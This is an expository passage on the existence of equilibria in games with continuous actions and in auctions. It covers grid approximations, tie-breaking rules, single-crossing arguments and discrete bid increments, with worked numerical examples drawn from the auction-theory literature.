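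Khan and colleagues reply that their limits never require averaging over one player at a time. On a finite grid, multiplying the players' ordinary probabilities gives the probability of every pair of actions. The limit of these joint probabilities assigns a probability to every event, including the event that player 1's number is larger. Each player therefore has one well-defined expected payoff in each limit.

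The reply solves the mathematical problem, but the result still depends on the grids. In the larger-number game, limits of grid equilibria can give player 1 a payoff of 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the largest number in his grid is above, equal to or below the largest in his rival's. If we also accept finitely additive equilibria that are not limits of grid equilibria, any payoff from −1 to 1 is possible.

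Finitely additive strategies also, in effect, add points to the model that its author did not include. For example, a choice just under 1/2 behaves like a new point that is below 1/2 but above every number less than 1/2. One might object that a modeller who wanted such points would have included them. In *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies*, an earlier draft of the 2026 paper, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2025) reply that it is better to think of these points as having been in the model all along, even though nobody mentioned them.

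### What a continuum stands for

Khan and colleagues conclude that a game with a continuum of actions is not fully specified until one says which large finite sets the continuum represents. On this view, the Sion–Wolfe game has several values without paradox, because the usual description leaves out which player can get closer to 1/2.

Aspect and Ewerhart disagree. They accept that changing the payoffs at selected points or allowing finitely additive strategies can produce a solution, but write that these approaches "do not constitute a solution to the original game". They see their grid results as a warning against using finite approximations to predict what players will do.

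The economist Matthew Jackson has also questioned such approximations. *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions* (Jackson, 2005) gives a simple example without an equilibrium, in which an item's value to a bidder has a private part and a part common to all bidders, and bidders have private information about both. Khan and colleagues cite a 2009 article by Jackson for the view that equilibria of large finite games are misleading if the usual continuous model has none. They respond that critics would need a principled reason to reject finite approximations, one that outweighs the benefits of a theory in which every game has an equilibrium.

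Which view is more convincing depends on why the model uses a continuum. If the Sion–Wolfe game represents a battle between armies of 1,000 soldiers, with 500 more stationed at the second battlefield, the finite game is the real one and its value is 2/5. The continuum is then a convenient approximation, but a poor one near 1/2. If nothing in the situation limits how finely either player can choose, there is no reason to prefer 2/5 to the other values. The grids then show only that the outcome depends on who can get closer to 1/2, which Sion and Wolfe's analysis already implies.

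A continuous game also doesn't always have a natural finite version. Stinchcombe describes a game in which player 1 chooses a number a from 0 to 1, and player 2 sees it and chooses a number b. Three later players want to know a secret. One learns it unless b = a, another unless b = a², and the third unless b = √a, so player 2 can decide which of them to keep uninformed. Sometimes player 1 gets to see b and change his number, which gives him the same power.

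To preserve these options, each player's grid must contain every number on the other's, along with its square and its square root. No finite grids can do this, because if one grid contains 1/2, the other must contain 1/4, the first must then contain 1/16, and so on without end. Stinchcombe therefore approximates player 2's strategies instead of his actions. A finite list of strategies can include the rules "copy player 1's number", "square it" and "take its square root", which preserve player 2's options whatever number player 1 chooses.

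## How does the method prove that auctions with private information have equilibria?

Payoffs in an auction jump only at ties. If ties have probability zero in the limit of a sequence of grid equilibria, the proof for continuous payoffs still works and the limit is an equilibrium. In the auction with known values of 2 and 1, ties can still have positive probability in the limit because each bidder may make the same bid every time. Private information tends to spread bids out because a bidder who values the item more usually wants to bid more.

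*Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria* (Athey, 2001) proves that auctions with private information have pure equilibria. Athey finds one for each finite set of bids, takes a limit as the sets become finer, and shows that no ties remain.

### Higher types want higher bids

A strategy is non-decreasing if higher types never bid less than lower types. Athey's single-crossing condition applies to a bidder whose rivals all use such strategies. If one of his types weakly prefers a higher bid to a lower one, all his higher types must too, and the same must hold for strict preference. The higher bid's expected payoff minus the lower bid's can therefore change from negative to positive as his type rises, but never back.

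First-price auctions with independent private values satisfy the condition. Let P(b) be the chance of winning with a bid of b. For a bidder with value v, the gain from bidding b′ instead of a lower bid b is

(v − b′)P(b′) − (v − b)P(b) = v[P(b′) − P(b)] − [b′P(b′) − bP(b)].

Raising a bid from b to b′ never lowers the chance of winning, so the gain from doing so never falls as the bidder's value v rises. The same is true in an all-pay auction, where the gain is v[P(b′) − P(b)] − (b′ − b) and P(b) is the probability that a bid of b wins.

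If types are correlated, P itself changes with the bidder's type. Economists then usually assume that types are affiliated, which roughly means that a high type for one bidder makes high types for the others more likely, even when the types are already known to lie within certain ranges. Athey shows that first-price auctions with affiliated private values satisfy single crossing. For all-pay auctions, her result requires independent types.

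Without single crossing, a game with finitely many actions may have no pure equilibrium. Athey cites a 1982 version of Matching Pennies by Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal, in which the players' types are correlated but do not affect their payoffs. Player 1 wants to match player 2, so he has a non-decreasing best reply to any non-decreasing strategy. Player 2 wants to differ, so her best reply to a non-decreasing strategy is non-increasing.

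### A fixed point in the jump points

With finitely many bids, a non-decreasing strategy is a step function determined by the types at which the bid jumps. If the permitted bids are 0, 1/4 and 1/2 and values run from 0 to 1, a strategy has two jump points. In the equilibrium of this auction worked out earlier, they are 1/3 and 1. The possible pairs of jump points, with the first no greater than the second, form a triangle, so each strategy corresponds to a point in a compact convex set even though there are infinitely many types.

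Athey applies Kakutani's theorem to these points.

1. Every type has a best bid because there are finitely many bids. By single crossing, one can choose the best bids so that they never fall as the type rises, so some vector of jump points is a best reply.
2. The set of best replies is convex. Suppose a bidder does equally well by switching from 0 to 1/4 at a value of 0.3 or at a value of 0.5. Every type between 0.3 and 0.5 must then find the two bids equally good, so he can switch at any value in between. Athey uses single crossing to extend this to strategies with many jumps.
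3. Expected payoffs are continuous in the jump points. Moving a jump point slightly changes the bids of only a small fraction of types, provided no single type has positive probability. The best replies therefore have a closed graph.

The fixed point is a pure equilibrium in non-decreasing strategies. Players adjust the types at which they switch from one bid to the next, rather than the probabilities of their actions as in Nash's proof. Rivals are still uncertain about a player's bid, but because they don't know the player's type. The argument fails in the earlier auction without a pure equilibrium, where each bidder values the item at 0 or 8 ticks. The value 8 has probability one half, and a pure strategy assigns it a single bid, so changing that bid moves all of that probability at once.

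### How ties disappear in the limit

By Helly's selection theorem, any bounded sequence of non-decreasing functions has a subsequence that converges to a non-decreasing function. As the sets of bids become finer, a subsequence of the non-decreasing grid equilibria therefore converges to a pure strategy for each bidder. This rules out the loss of coordination in the example where players act on the nth binary digit of a shared number, since those strategies rise and fall more often as n grows.

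It remains to show that no two bidders make the same bid with positive probability in the limit. Athey argues that bidders who did would outbid each other. Suppose two bidders with independent private values each bid 0.5 with probability 0.2 in the limit. On a fine enough grid, almost all the types that bid 0.5 in the limit bid between 0.499 and 0.501. A bidder who makes the lowest of these bids beats almost none of the rival types in this range and at best ties with them.

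If he bid 0.502 instead, he would beat them all. His chance of winning would rise by at least about 0.1, while his price would rise by at most 0.003. If his value is at least 0.6, he gains about 0.01 from the extra wins and loses at most 0.003 from the higher price, so these types do not use the lowest bid in the range. The same argument then rules out the next bid, and so on up to 0.501, which contradicts the assumption that they bid in this range. On finer grids the range is narrower, so the argument also covers values closer to 0.5. The share of types it does not cover shrinks to zero, because no single value has positive probability.

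This argument assumes that the bidders want to win at about 0.5. A bidder who never wins may bid more than the item is worth to him. Suppose bidder 1's value is continuously distributed between 2 and 3, and bidder 2's between 0 and 1. If bidder 1 always bids 1 and bidder 2 always bids one tick less, neither can gain on a fine grid by changing his bid. As the tick shrinks, both bids converge to 1, and if a coin toss breaks the tie, the limit is not an equilibrium. So even with private information, a sequence of grid equilibria can converge to something that is not an equilibrium.

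Athey excludes such sequences by requiring each bidder's lowest types, a small share of the total, to stay out of the auction. Every bid then has some chance of winning, so bidding above one's value leads to an expected loss. On each grid, she lets this share shrink to zero and uses the limiting equilibrium.

For auctions with interdependent values, Athey also assumes that the average value to a bidder of the items he wins, before subtracting the price, does not fall as he bids more. This always holds with private values. In the limit, a single bidder may still make some bid with positive probability, but this is not a problem because almost none of his rivals' types make exactly that bid.

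The result allows bidders to have different distributions of values and different reserve prices, which are the lowest bids the seller accepts. Bernard Lebrun used a similar limit argument in 1996 for independent private values with unequal bidders. Eric Maskin and John Riley did so in 2000 for affiliated private values and for interdependent values with independent types. According to Athey, Maskin and Riley did not cover reserve prices or auctions where bidders receive separate estimates of one common value. Her theorem covers both, but for general affiliated types and interdependent values it covers only two bidders.

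### Three or more bidders with interdependent values

*On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* (Reny and Zamir, 2004) extended the result to any number of bidders. It assumes that each bidder's type is a single number, that types are affiliated, and that a higher type for any bidder never makes the item worth less to anyone. The difficulty is that single crossing can fail under these assumptions, and one of the paper's examples shows how a tie can cause this.

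An item is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2's type is high, and nothing if it is low. Bidder 2's type is equally likely to be high or low. Bidder 3's type does not affect the item's value, but it is high with probability 1/2 if bidder 1's type is low and 2/3 if bidder 1's type is high. Bidders 2 and 3 each bid 0 if their own type is low and 120 if it is high. Bidder 1 may bid 0, 120 or 167, and ties are split evenly. A bid of 0 earns him nothing, and the table shows his expected payoff from bidding 120 or 167.

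| Bidder 1's type | Bids 120 | Bids 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 1 |

Bidder 1's best bid falls from 167 to 120 as his type rises. A bid of 167 always wins an item worth 168 on average. If he bids 120, he benefits when bidder 3 also bids 120. If the item is worthless, bidder 3's bid cuts bidder 1's chance of winning it from 1 to 1/2, which saves him 60. If the item is valuable, he is already tied with bidder 2, and bidder 3's bid cuts his chance from 1/2 to 1/3, which costs him only 36. When bidder 1's type is high, bidder 3 is more likely to bid 120, so bidding 120 becomes more attractive to bidder 1.

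Reny and Zamir prove that, apart from such ties, single crossing can fail only between bids that lose money. In a second example, both bids give bidder 1 an expected loss of 1 when his type is low. When his type is high, he expects to lose 2/3 with the lower bid and 5/6 with the higher one, so he prefers the lower bid. This failure is harmless because a bidder who can stay out for free never chooses a bid with an expected loss.

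To avoid ties, Reny and Zamir give the bidders different grids. With three bidders, for example, bidder 1 might be allowed to bid 1, 4 or 7 cents and so on, bidder 2 to bid 2, 5 or 8 cents, and bidder 3 to bid 3, 6 or 9 cents. Any of them may decline to bid, but no two share a serious bid, meaning one that could win. The single-crossing property now holds wherever Athey's fixed-point argument needs it, so each of these grid games has a pure equilibrium in non-decreasing strategies.

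Bids from different grids can still converge to the same number, so ties might reappear in the limit. A tied bidder would rather bid slightly more if values are private, but he might not if they are interdependent, because winning a tie can mean the item is worth less than he thought, as it did for the buyer of the used car.

Splitting ties evenly solves this problem. A bidder is most likely to win a tie when few rivals have matched his bid. Under affiliation, the rivals' types tend to be low in those cases, and so does the item's value to him, so the ties he wins are worse than average. If his tied bid does not lose money, bidding slightly more wins him the better ties too and does at least as well. On the grids, a bidder's chance of winning also never rises when his rivals' types rise, so a similar argument applies to near-ties. Reny and Zamir conclude that each bidder in a limiting tie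 would have to win it for certain, which two bidders cannot both do.

Ties can occur in equilibrium under some other tie-breaking rules. In another of their examples, the item's value to each of two bidders is the other's type, and the types are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If ties go to the bidder who values the item more, it is an equilibrium for both always to bid 1/2. Each bidder then makes a profit on average, because they win only when the item is worth more to them than to the other bidder. A higher bid would always win, but it would earn no profit on average because the item's average value is 1/2.

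### When higher types bid less

The monotone method does not extend to second-price auctions under the same assumptions. Reny and Zamir give an example with three bidders. Bidder 1's type is 1 or 2, bidder 2's is 0 or 4, and bidder 3's is 0 or 3. Bidder 1 values the item at the sum of bidder 1's and bidder 2's types, while bidders 2 and 3 each value it at their own type. The types of bidders 1 and 3 are always both low or both high. Bidder 2's type is independent of theirs and is 0 with a probability p between 2/3 and 1.

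Bidders 2 and 3 bid their values, since any other strategy is weakly dominated (never better than bidding one's value, and sometimes worse). If bidder 1's type is 1, bidder 3 bids 0. The item is then worth 1 to bidder 1 when bidder 2 bids 0, and 5 when bidder 2 bids 4. Bidder 1 wants to win in both cases, so he bids more than 4.

If bidder 1's type is 2, bidder 3 bids 3. If bidder 1 always won, he would lose 1 when bidder 2 bids 0 and gain 2 when bidder 2 bids 4. Because p exceeds 2/3, he would lose money on average, so he bids less than 3. The auction has a pure equilibrium, but in it bidder 1 bids less when his type is higher.

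In a first-price auction, a bidder's bid can also fall as his type rises if types have several parts. Suppose bidder 1 values an item at 6, and two rivals share a common value Z, drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The rivals compete with each other until both bid Z. Bidder 1's best reply is 3, which always wins and earns 3, whereas a bid of 1 would win half the time and earn 2.5 on average. Now suppose good public news raises the rivals' value to 7 whenever Z is at least 2. Bidder 1 can no longer profitably win in those cases, so he bids 1. In Reny and Zamir's full example, this news is part of bidder 1's own type, so he bids less when his type is higher.

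### An auction with no equilibrium under a coin toss

In these examples an equilibrium still exists. But *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2002) shows that an auction with private information may have no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores the bidders' types.

Their example is a first-price auction with two bidders, whose types t₁ and t₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The item is worth 5 + t₁ − 4t₂ to bidder 1 and 5 + t₂ − 4t₁ to bidder 2, so a higher type raises the item's value to the bidder who has it and lowers its value to his rival. Single crossing holds because a bidder's own type is simply added to his value for the item. Athey's argument therefore gives a pure equilibrium on every grid, and problems arise only in the limit as the grid becomes finer.

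When bids must be multiples of 0.01 and a coin toss breaks ties, the grid game has an equilibrium in which bidder 2 always bids 3.50 and bidder 1 bids as follows.

| Bidder 1's type | Bid |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 3.49 |
| From 0.50 to 0.52 | 3.50 |
| Above 0.52 | 3.51 |

Bidder 2's type averages 1/2, so the item is worth an average of 3 + t₁ to bidder 1, who wants to win at 3.50 only if his type is above 1/2. Bidder 2 wins mainly against types below 1/2, and the item is then worth an average of 4 + t₂ to him. If he bid more, he would also win against types above 1/2, but the item would then be worth an average of only 2 + t₂, which is at most 3.

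As the tick shrinks, all these bids converge to 3.5. If a coin toss broke the tie there, bidder 1 would win half the time even when his type is 0, and would pay 3.5 for an item worth 3 on average. He would rather bid less, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

Jackson and colleagues originally claimed that this auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores types. Andreas Blume found an equilibrium for the rule that bidder 1 wins every tie. In it, bidder 2 always bids 3.5, and bidder 1 bids 3.5 if his type is at least 1/2 and slightly less otherwise. The *Supplement to Corrigendum to “Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information”* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2004) confirms that no equilibrium exists if both bidders have a positive chance of winning a tie.

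The supplement also changes the auction slightly so that the original claim holds for every rule that ignores types. With probability below 1/200, the seller has two items instead of one. In that case, he draws a random number between 0 and 6 and gives a free item to each bidder who bid more than that number. The proof assumes that an equilibrium exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Raising a bid always increases the chance of getting an item, so higher types bid at least as much as lower types. Both bidders must also have the same lowest bid, b. If one had a lower minimum, he could raise it and improve his chance of a free item at no cost.
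2. The lowest bid b is below 4.75, since otherwise at least one bidder would lose money on average.
3. Both bidders bid b with positive probability. Suppose bidder 2 did not. Bidder 1's lowest types would then almost never win when there is one item. By bidding slightly more they could beat bidder 2's lowest types, against whom the item is worth nearly 5.
4. If either bidder can win a tie at b, take two of bidder 1's types that bid b. The lower type must be willing to win the tie, or he would bid slightly less. The higher type values the item more, so he strictly gains from winning and would bid slightly more to make sure of it.
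5. If one bidder wins every tie at b, call him bidder 1. Bidder 2 must then bid b whatever his type, because a higher bid would win him extra items only against types that make them worth less than he pays. The item is therefore worth 3 on average to bidder 1's lowest types, so b is at most 3. But at that price bidder 2 would gain by bidding slightly more and winning the ties.

### Letting the bidders report their types

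Jackson and colleagues restore the existence of equilibrium by letting the tie-breaking rule depend on what bidders report about their types. Bidders can report anything without penalty and nobody can check the reports, so the rule must give them no reason to lie. They prove that, with this addition, a solution exists for a general class of games with private information.

The auction with values 5 + t₁ − 4t₂ and 5 + t₂ − 4t₁ has an equilibrium in which both bidders always bid 3.5, if ties go to bidder 1 when he reports a type of at least 1/2 and to bidder 2 otherwise. Bidder 1's expected profit from winning is t₁ − 1/2, so he reports truthfully. Bidder 2 wins only when bidder 1's type is below 1/2, and he makes a profit on average. If he bid more, he would also win against higher types, where he would lose money on average. The same tie-breaking rule gives an equilibrium in the modified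 auction, because the chance of a free item is too small to change these decisions.

The bidders' reports of their types replace information that is lost in the limit. On the grid, bidder 1's low types bid 3.49 and his high types bid 3.51, but in the limit both bid 3.5. The sharing rules of Simon and Zame depend only on the actions, so they cannot treat these types differently. Truthful reporting is consistent with equilibrium because a type that could gain in the limit by posing as another could also have gained on a fine grid by copying the other type's bid.

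### A second-price auction with private and common parts

The same problem arises in Jackson's second-price example. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 times a private part plus 0.6 times a common part. Each bidder's private part is independent and equally likely to be 0, 1/99, 2/99 and so on up to 1. The common part is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each bidder knows his own private part and usually the common part, but with a very small probability he learns nothing about the common part.

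This auction has degenerate equilibria, such as one where bidder 1 always bids 1 and everyone else bids 0. Jackson shows that it has no symmetric equilibrium, and no equilibrium that avoids both dominated strategies and limits of dominated strategies. The proof for two bidders uses an uninformed bidder whose private component of value is 0.

In either kind of equilibrium, a bidder who knows the common part must bid exactly what the item is worth to him. An uninformed bidder with private part 0 must bid between 0 and 0.6. If he bids 0.4/99 (about 0.004) or more, the rivals he beats almost always know that the common part is 0. The item is then worthless to him, and he loses money on average. He must therefore bid less than that.

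Only two types of rival bid so little. One has private part 0 and knows that the common part is 0, so he bids 0, and beating him brings no profit or loss. The other has private part 0 and is uninformed. Against him the item is worth 0.3 on average, so each of the two uninformed bidders would want to outbid the other for certain. They cannot both do so, so neither kind of equilibrium exists.

Jackson reports that an equilibrium does exist if tied items go to a bidder with the highest private component of value. He leaves open whether one would exist under the usual tie-breaking rule if types were continuously distributed. Ties might still matter in that case, because a rival could make the same bid with a high private component or with good news about the common component, and a bidder cares which it is.

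### Private values and continuously distributed types

With private values, a bidder learns nothing from a tie about what the item is worth to him. Jackson and Swinkels (2005) prove in *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions* that a wide class of private-value auctions have equilibria, possibly in mixed strategies. The class includes auctions with any standard pricing rule, auctions in which bidders want several units, and double auctions, in which both buyers and sellers submit offers. They also prove that the set of equilibria does not depend on the tie-breaking rule.

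The proof starts from an equilibrium in which tie-breaking may depend on reported types, then shows that ties have probability zero. This step assumes that the distribution of types is atomless, meaning that no single type has positive probability. A bidder who ties at a price below his value would rather bid slightly more, and one who ties at a price above it would rather lose. Only a bidder whose value equals the price is indifferent, and an atomless distribution gives that value probability zero. The auction with known values of 2 and 1 doesn't satisfy the assumption, because each bidder's value has probability one.

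The tie-breaking result cannot apply to equilibria that rely on bidders bidding more than their values. For example, suppose bidder 1's value lies between 2 and 3 and bidder 2's lies between 0 and 1. Both bidders always bidding 1 is an equilibrium if bidder 1 wins ties, but not if a coin toss decides them.

### Adding noise instead of using a grid

In *Existence of Equilibria in Private-Value Auctions* (2010), Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson avoid both grids and affiliation. They begin with a modified first-price auction in which everyone who makes the highest bid wins a copy of the item. Matching the highest rival bid is then enough to win, so every type has a best bid. But this auction also has a useless equilibrium in which everyone makes the lowest bid and wins a copy.

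To rule out ties, Govindan and Wilson suppose that small random errors distort the bids before they reach the auctioneer. A bidder whose bid is in a cluster of similar bids can then improve his chance of winning by raising it a little. As the errors shrink to zero, the equilibria have a limit without ties, which is also an equilibrium of the original auction. The bidders' values need only have a positive, continuous joint density.

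*Existence of Equilibria in Auctions with Interdependent Values* (Govindan and Wilson, 2010) applies the same approach to first-price auctions, with a proof for two symmetric bidders. It assumes that a higher type raises a bidder's expected value whatever he learns about his rival. *Existence of Equilibria in All-Pay Auctions* (Govindan and Wilson, 2010) covers any number of bidders with interdependent values, and needs only positive, continuous value functions and a positive, continuous density. Avoiding the assumption of affiliation matters because, as Govindan and Wilson note, de Castro has shown that most continuous densities, in a precise mathematical sense, violate it. However, the equilibria may be mixed, whereas Athey, and Reny and Zamir, obtain pure-strategy equilibria in which higher types bid more.

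The table shows when grid equilibria lead to an equilibrium of the original auction with ties split evenly. "Selected" means one chooses the grid equilibria by first making each bidder's lowest types stay out.

| Auction | Information | Are limits of grid equilibria equilibria? |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Affiliated private values, atomless types | Yes, if selected (Athey) |
| All-pay | Independent private values, atomless types | Yes, if selected (Athey) |
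| First-price, three or more unequal bidders | Interdependent values that rise with every type, affiliated atomless types | Yes, if selected and the grids share no serious bid (Reny and Zamir) |
| Other standard private-value auctions, including double auctions | Private values, atomless types | Yes, if ties have probability zero in the limit |
| First-price | Known values of 2 and 1 | Some are, but others end in a tie at 1 |
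| First-price | Values 5 + t₁ − 4t₂ and 5 + t₂ − 4t₁ | No, because no equilibrium exists unless tie-breaking changes |
| Second-price | Private and common parts, finitely many types | Not for symmetric grid equilibria, because no symmetric equilibrium exists |

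## How much does a bid grid change what bidders are predicted to do?

Real bids come in cents or larger steps. At the wholesale fish auction in Looe, in the UK, the steps range from 1p to 10p, according to *Revenue implications of choosing discrete bid levels*. In such cases the continuous auction is an approximation of the grid game that people actually play. *First Price Auction* quotes Amnon Rapoport and Wilfred Amaldoss, who wrote in 2004 that theorists use continuous strategies mostly because they are easier to analyze, not because they are realistic.

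### Values and bids on the same grid

*The importance of being discrete* (Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon, 2021) puts both values and bids on a grid. Each bidder's value and bid are whole numbers of ticks from 0 to some maximum. Values are private, independent and, in the main results, uniformly distributed. If the highest bids tie, either a random draw picks the winner or nobody wins. If the range of values in money stays fixed, a smaller tick means more possible values.

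The usual continuous versions of these auctions have a symmetric pure equilibrium, so Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon look for one on the grid, excluding weakly dominated strategies. The table shows their results.

| Auction | Random draw settles ties | Nobody wins a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Bid the value | Bid the value or one tick more |
| First-price, two bidders | Bid half the value, rounded down, if the number of values is even; none if it is odd and at least 11 | Bid half the value, with everyone rounding down or everyone rounding up |
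| First-price, three bidders | Bid two-thirds of the value, rounded down; none if the highest value is a multiple of three ticks and at least 10 | None with five or more values |
| All-pay, any number of bidders | None with 11 or more values | None with 11 or more values |

When a two-bidder first-price auction with a bid grid has a symmetric pure equilibrium, that equilibrium converges to the one with continuous bids as the gap between allowed bids shrinks. In other cases, no symmetric pure equilibrium exists, however small the gap is.

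The difference between even and odd numbers of values comes from the top of the range. Suppose two bidders have values from 0 to 9 ticks, and a coin toss settles ties. If the rival bids half his value, rounded down, each bid from 0 to 4 comes from two of his ten values. A bid of b therefore wins with probability (2b + 1)/10, and a bidder with value v earns (v − b)(2b + 1)/10 on average. That average is highest when b is half of v, rounded down, so the strategy is a best reply to itself.

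The equilibrium fails if a value of 10 is added. The rival bids 5 only if his value is 10, so there are fewer ties to win at 5. A bidder with value 10 would therefore deviate to 4, which earns him (10 − 4) × 9/11 = 4.91 ticks, compared with (10 − 5) × 10.5/11 = 4.77 from bidding 5.

But he gains only 0.14 ticks, and bidders with lower values gain nothing. For larger odd numbers of values, the gain stays below a quarter of a tick. If bids are in cents and values run up to $9.99, bidding half one's value, rounded down, is an exact equilibrium. It stops being exact if values run up to $10.00, because one type in 1,001 could then gain a little, though less than a quarter of a cent.

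### A case with three bidders

Suppose three bidders have values from 0 to 4 ticks in a first-price auction, and nobody wins a tie. A bidder with value 2 must bid 1, because a bid of 0 never wins and a bid of 2 earns nothing. For the same reasons, a bidder with value 3 must choose between 1 and 2.

If everyone with value 3 bid 1, that bid would beat only rivals with values of 0 or 1 and earn at most 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32. A bidder who bid 2 instead would beat all rivals with values up to 3 and earn at least 1 × (4/5)² = 0.64. Bidders with value 3 therefore bid 2.

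That leaves the bidders with value 4, who must bid 2 or 3.

- If they all bid 2, each beats rivals with values up to 2 and earns 2 × (3/5)² = 0.72. By bidding 3 instead, he would win for certain and earn 1.
- If they all bid 3, each beats rivals with values up to 3 and earns 1 × (4/5)² = 0.64. By bidding 2 instead, he would earn 0.72.

Neither bid is a best reply to itself, so no symmetric pure equilibrium exists. Adding higher values does not create one, because the same two comparisons rule out every bid at value 4.

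An asymmetric equilibrium can come close to the one with continuous bids, in which everyone bids two-thirds of his value. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon give such an equilibrium for three bidders when nobody wins a tie and the number of values is not a multiple of three. At values of 5 ticks and above, bidder 2 uses only even bids, bidder 3 uses only odd bids, and bidder 1 uses both. Bidders 2 and 3 therefore never tie at these values, much as on the separate grids that Reny and Zamir use. At a value of 9 ticks, bidders 1, 2 and 3 bid 6, 6 and 5.

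Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon also searched by computer for pure equilibria in small auctions, with 6 to 10 values. They covered seven combinations of format, number of bidders and tie-breaking rule, and in six of them they report cases with no pure equilibrium of any kind. One of the six looks like a mistake, because their table lists no pure equilibrium for the two-bidder first-price auction with ten values and ties broken by a coin toss, but it is an equilibrium there for both bidders to bid half their value, rounded down.

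### Why the all-pay auction has no symmetric pure equilibrium

Suppose there are two bidders, neither wins a tie, and each has one of S equally likely values, where S is at least five. Raising a bid by one tick costs one tick and also beats a rival who bids exactly the original amount. If a rival makes that bid at m of the S values, the raise adds m/S to the chance of winning, which is worth vm/S to a bidder with value v.

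The highest bid must come from the highest value alone. If two or more values led to it, the highest-value bidder would gain almost two ticks by paying one more. But then some bidder would want to change his bid, however many values lead to the bid one tick lower. If none do, the highest-value bidder can save a tick without losing anything. If only one does, his last tick brings him less than it costs, so he would bid less. If two or more do, the bidder with the second-highest value would rather raise his bid.

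A mixed equilibrium avoids the problem by letting bidders with the same value randomize between two bids. A bidder with value v is indifferent to bidding one tick more if his current bid has total probability 1/v. With values from 0 to 10, four of the eleven types mix between neighbouring bids and the other seven make a single bid. In the continuous auction, the density of bids made by types near v is also 1/v when values and bids are measured in the same unit. The bids therefore converge to the continuous ones as the tick shrinks, even though no fine grid has a symmetric pure equilibrium.

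The same happens in a first-price auction that Reeves and Wellman (2012) solved by computer in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*. Two bidders have values from 0 to 8 ticks and may bid any whole number of ticks in that range.

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
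| Half the value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

A bidder with value 5 bids 2 with probability 0.455, and a bidder with value 8 bids 3 with probability 0.727. Every bid is within one tick of half the bidder's value.

### When bidders randomise over many bids

Bidders can also randomise over a much wider range of bids. A revised version of the paper, a chapter of *Three essays on auctions* (Rasooly, 2022), has an example of an all-pay auction with ten bidders and values from 0 to 29 ticks. A bidder with value 29 randomises over every bid from 19 to 26, and one with value 28 over every bid from 13 to 19. With at least 101 bidders, those with value 29 randomise over every bid from 0 to 28.

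These ranges arise because each type on the grid stands for an interval of continuous types, and randomises over roughly the bids they would make in the continuous auction. If ten bidders have values spread uniformly between 0 and 30, a bidder with value v in the continuous auction bids 27(v/30)¹⁰. Types between 29 and 30 bid from 19.2 to 27, and types between 28 and 29 bid from 13.5 to 19.2. The continuous bid rises by at most nine ticks for each tick of value, so the range of any one type's bids, measured in money, shrinks to zero as the tick does.

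Rasooly doubts that people randomise in this way. Rivals' values already make their bids hard to predict, so a bidder has little reason to add uncertainty. The bidder also has no strict incentive to choose the required probabilities, and calculating a best reply is harder when rivals randomise. These are good reasons to doubt that bidders literally randomise, but weaker reasons to doubt the equilibrium's predicted distribution of bids, since small differences in value that the grid leaves out could produce the same distribution without randomising.

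### Continuous values with discrete bids

Pure equilibria return when bids are discrete but values are continuous. In the three-bidder first-price auction where nobody wins a tie, bidders then switch from bidding 1 tick to 2 at a value of about 2.25 ticks, from 2 to 3 at 3.62, and from 3 to 4 at 5.06. None of these thresholds is a whole number, so bidders whose values must be whole numbers cannot switch bids at the right points.

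Michael Chwe studied discrete bids with continuous values in 1989, and Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon describe his result as similar to their own convergence result for two bidders. Cai, Wurman and Gong (2010), in *A Note on Discrete Bid First-Price Auction with General Value Distribution*, prove that a symmetric equilibrium exists for a general distribution of values and that, under certain conditions, it converges to the continuous one. Athey's argument implies that a limit of symmetric equilibria is itself an equilibrium if values are private, independent and drawn from an atomless distribution. Paarsch and Robert (2003), in *Testing Equilibrium Behaviour At First-Price, Sealed-Bid Auctions With Discrete Bid Increments*, write that the differences between discrete and continuous bidding "typically disappear" as the bid increments shrink.

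These results are consistent with the missing equilibria in the table, because the auctions there have discrete values as well as discrete bids. Bids can still converge when there is no pure equilibrium.

In the opposite case, where values are discrete and bids are continuous, bidders usually mix. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (2019) proves that the equilibrium in this case is unique and gives an algorithm for finding it. In the earlier auction, for example, two bidders each value the item at 0 or 8 ticks. If they may bid any amount, a bidder with value 8 bids at most b with probability b/(8 − b), for b up to 4. He earns 4 ticks on average, compared with about 3.9 on the grid, and his average bid is 2.45 ticks instead of 2.67.

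Moving from continuous bids to a grid can change more than mixing. In the wallet game, two bidders compete for the combined contents of their wallets, and each knows only what is in his own. With continuous bidding, it is an equilibrium for each to stay in until the price reaches twice the amount in his own wallet. *A note on the wallet game with discrete bid levels* (Gonçalves and Ray, 2017) shows that this is never an equilibrium in a rising-price auction with fixed bid levels.

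### What follows for laboratory experiments

Experimenters often derive a prediction from the continuous model and test it with discrete values and bids. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon point to a 1982 experiment by James Cox, Bruce Roberson and Vernon Smith, which used two bidders, an odd number of values and random tie-breaking. The experimenters wrongly stated that their first-price auction had a symmetric pure equilibrium. Charles Noussair and Jonathon Silver made the same claim in 2006 about an all-pay auction with six bidders and 1,000 values.

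The practical error is probably small in both cases. With six bidders, the bid in the continuous all-pay auction rises by at most five ticks for each tick of value, so a bidder with a given value should randomise over only about five or six neighbouring bids out of 1,000. Rasooly reports that the continuous theory approximated the grid equilibria fairly well in his experiments, although bidders still randomised in those equilibria.

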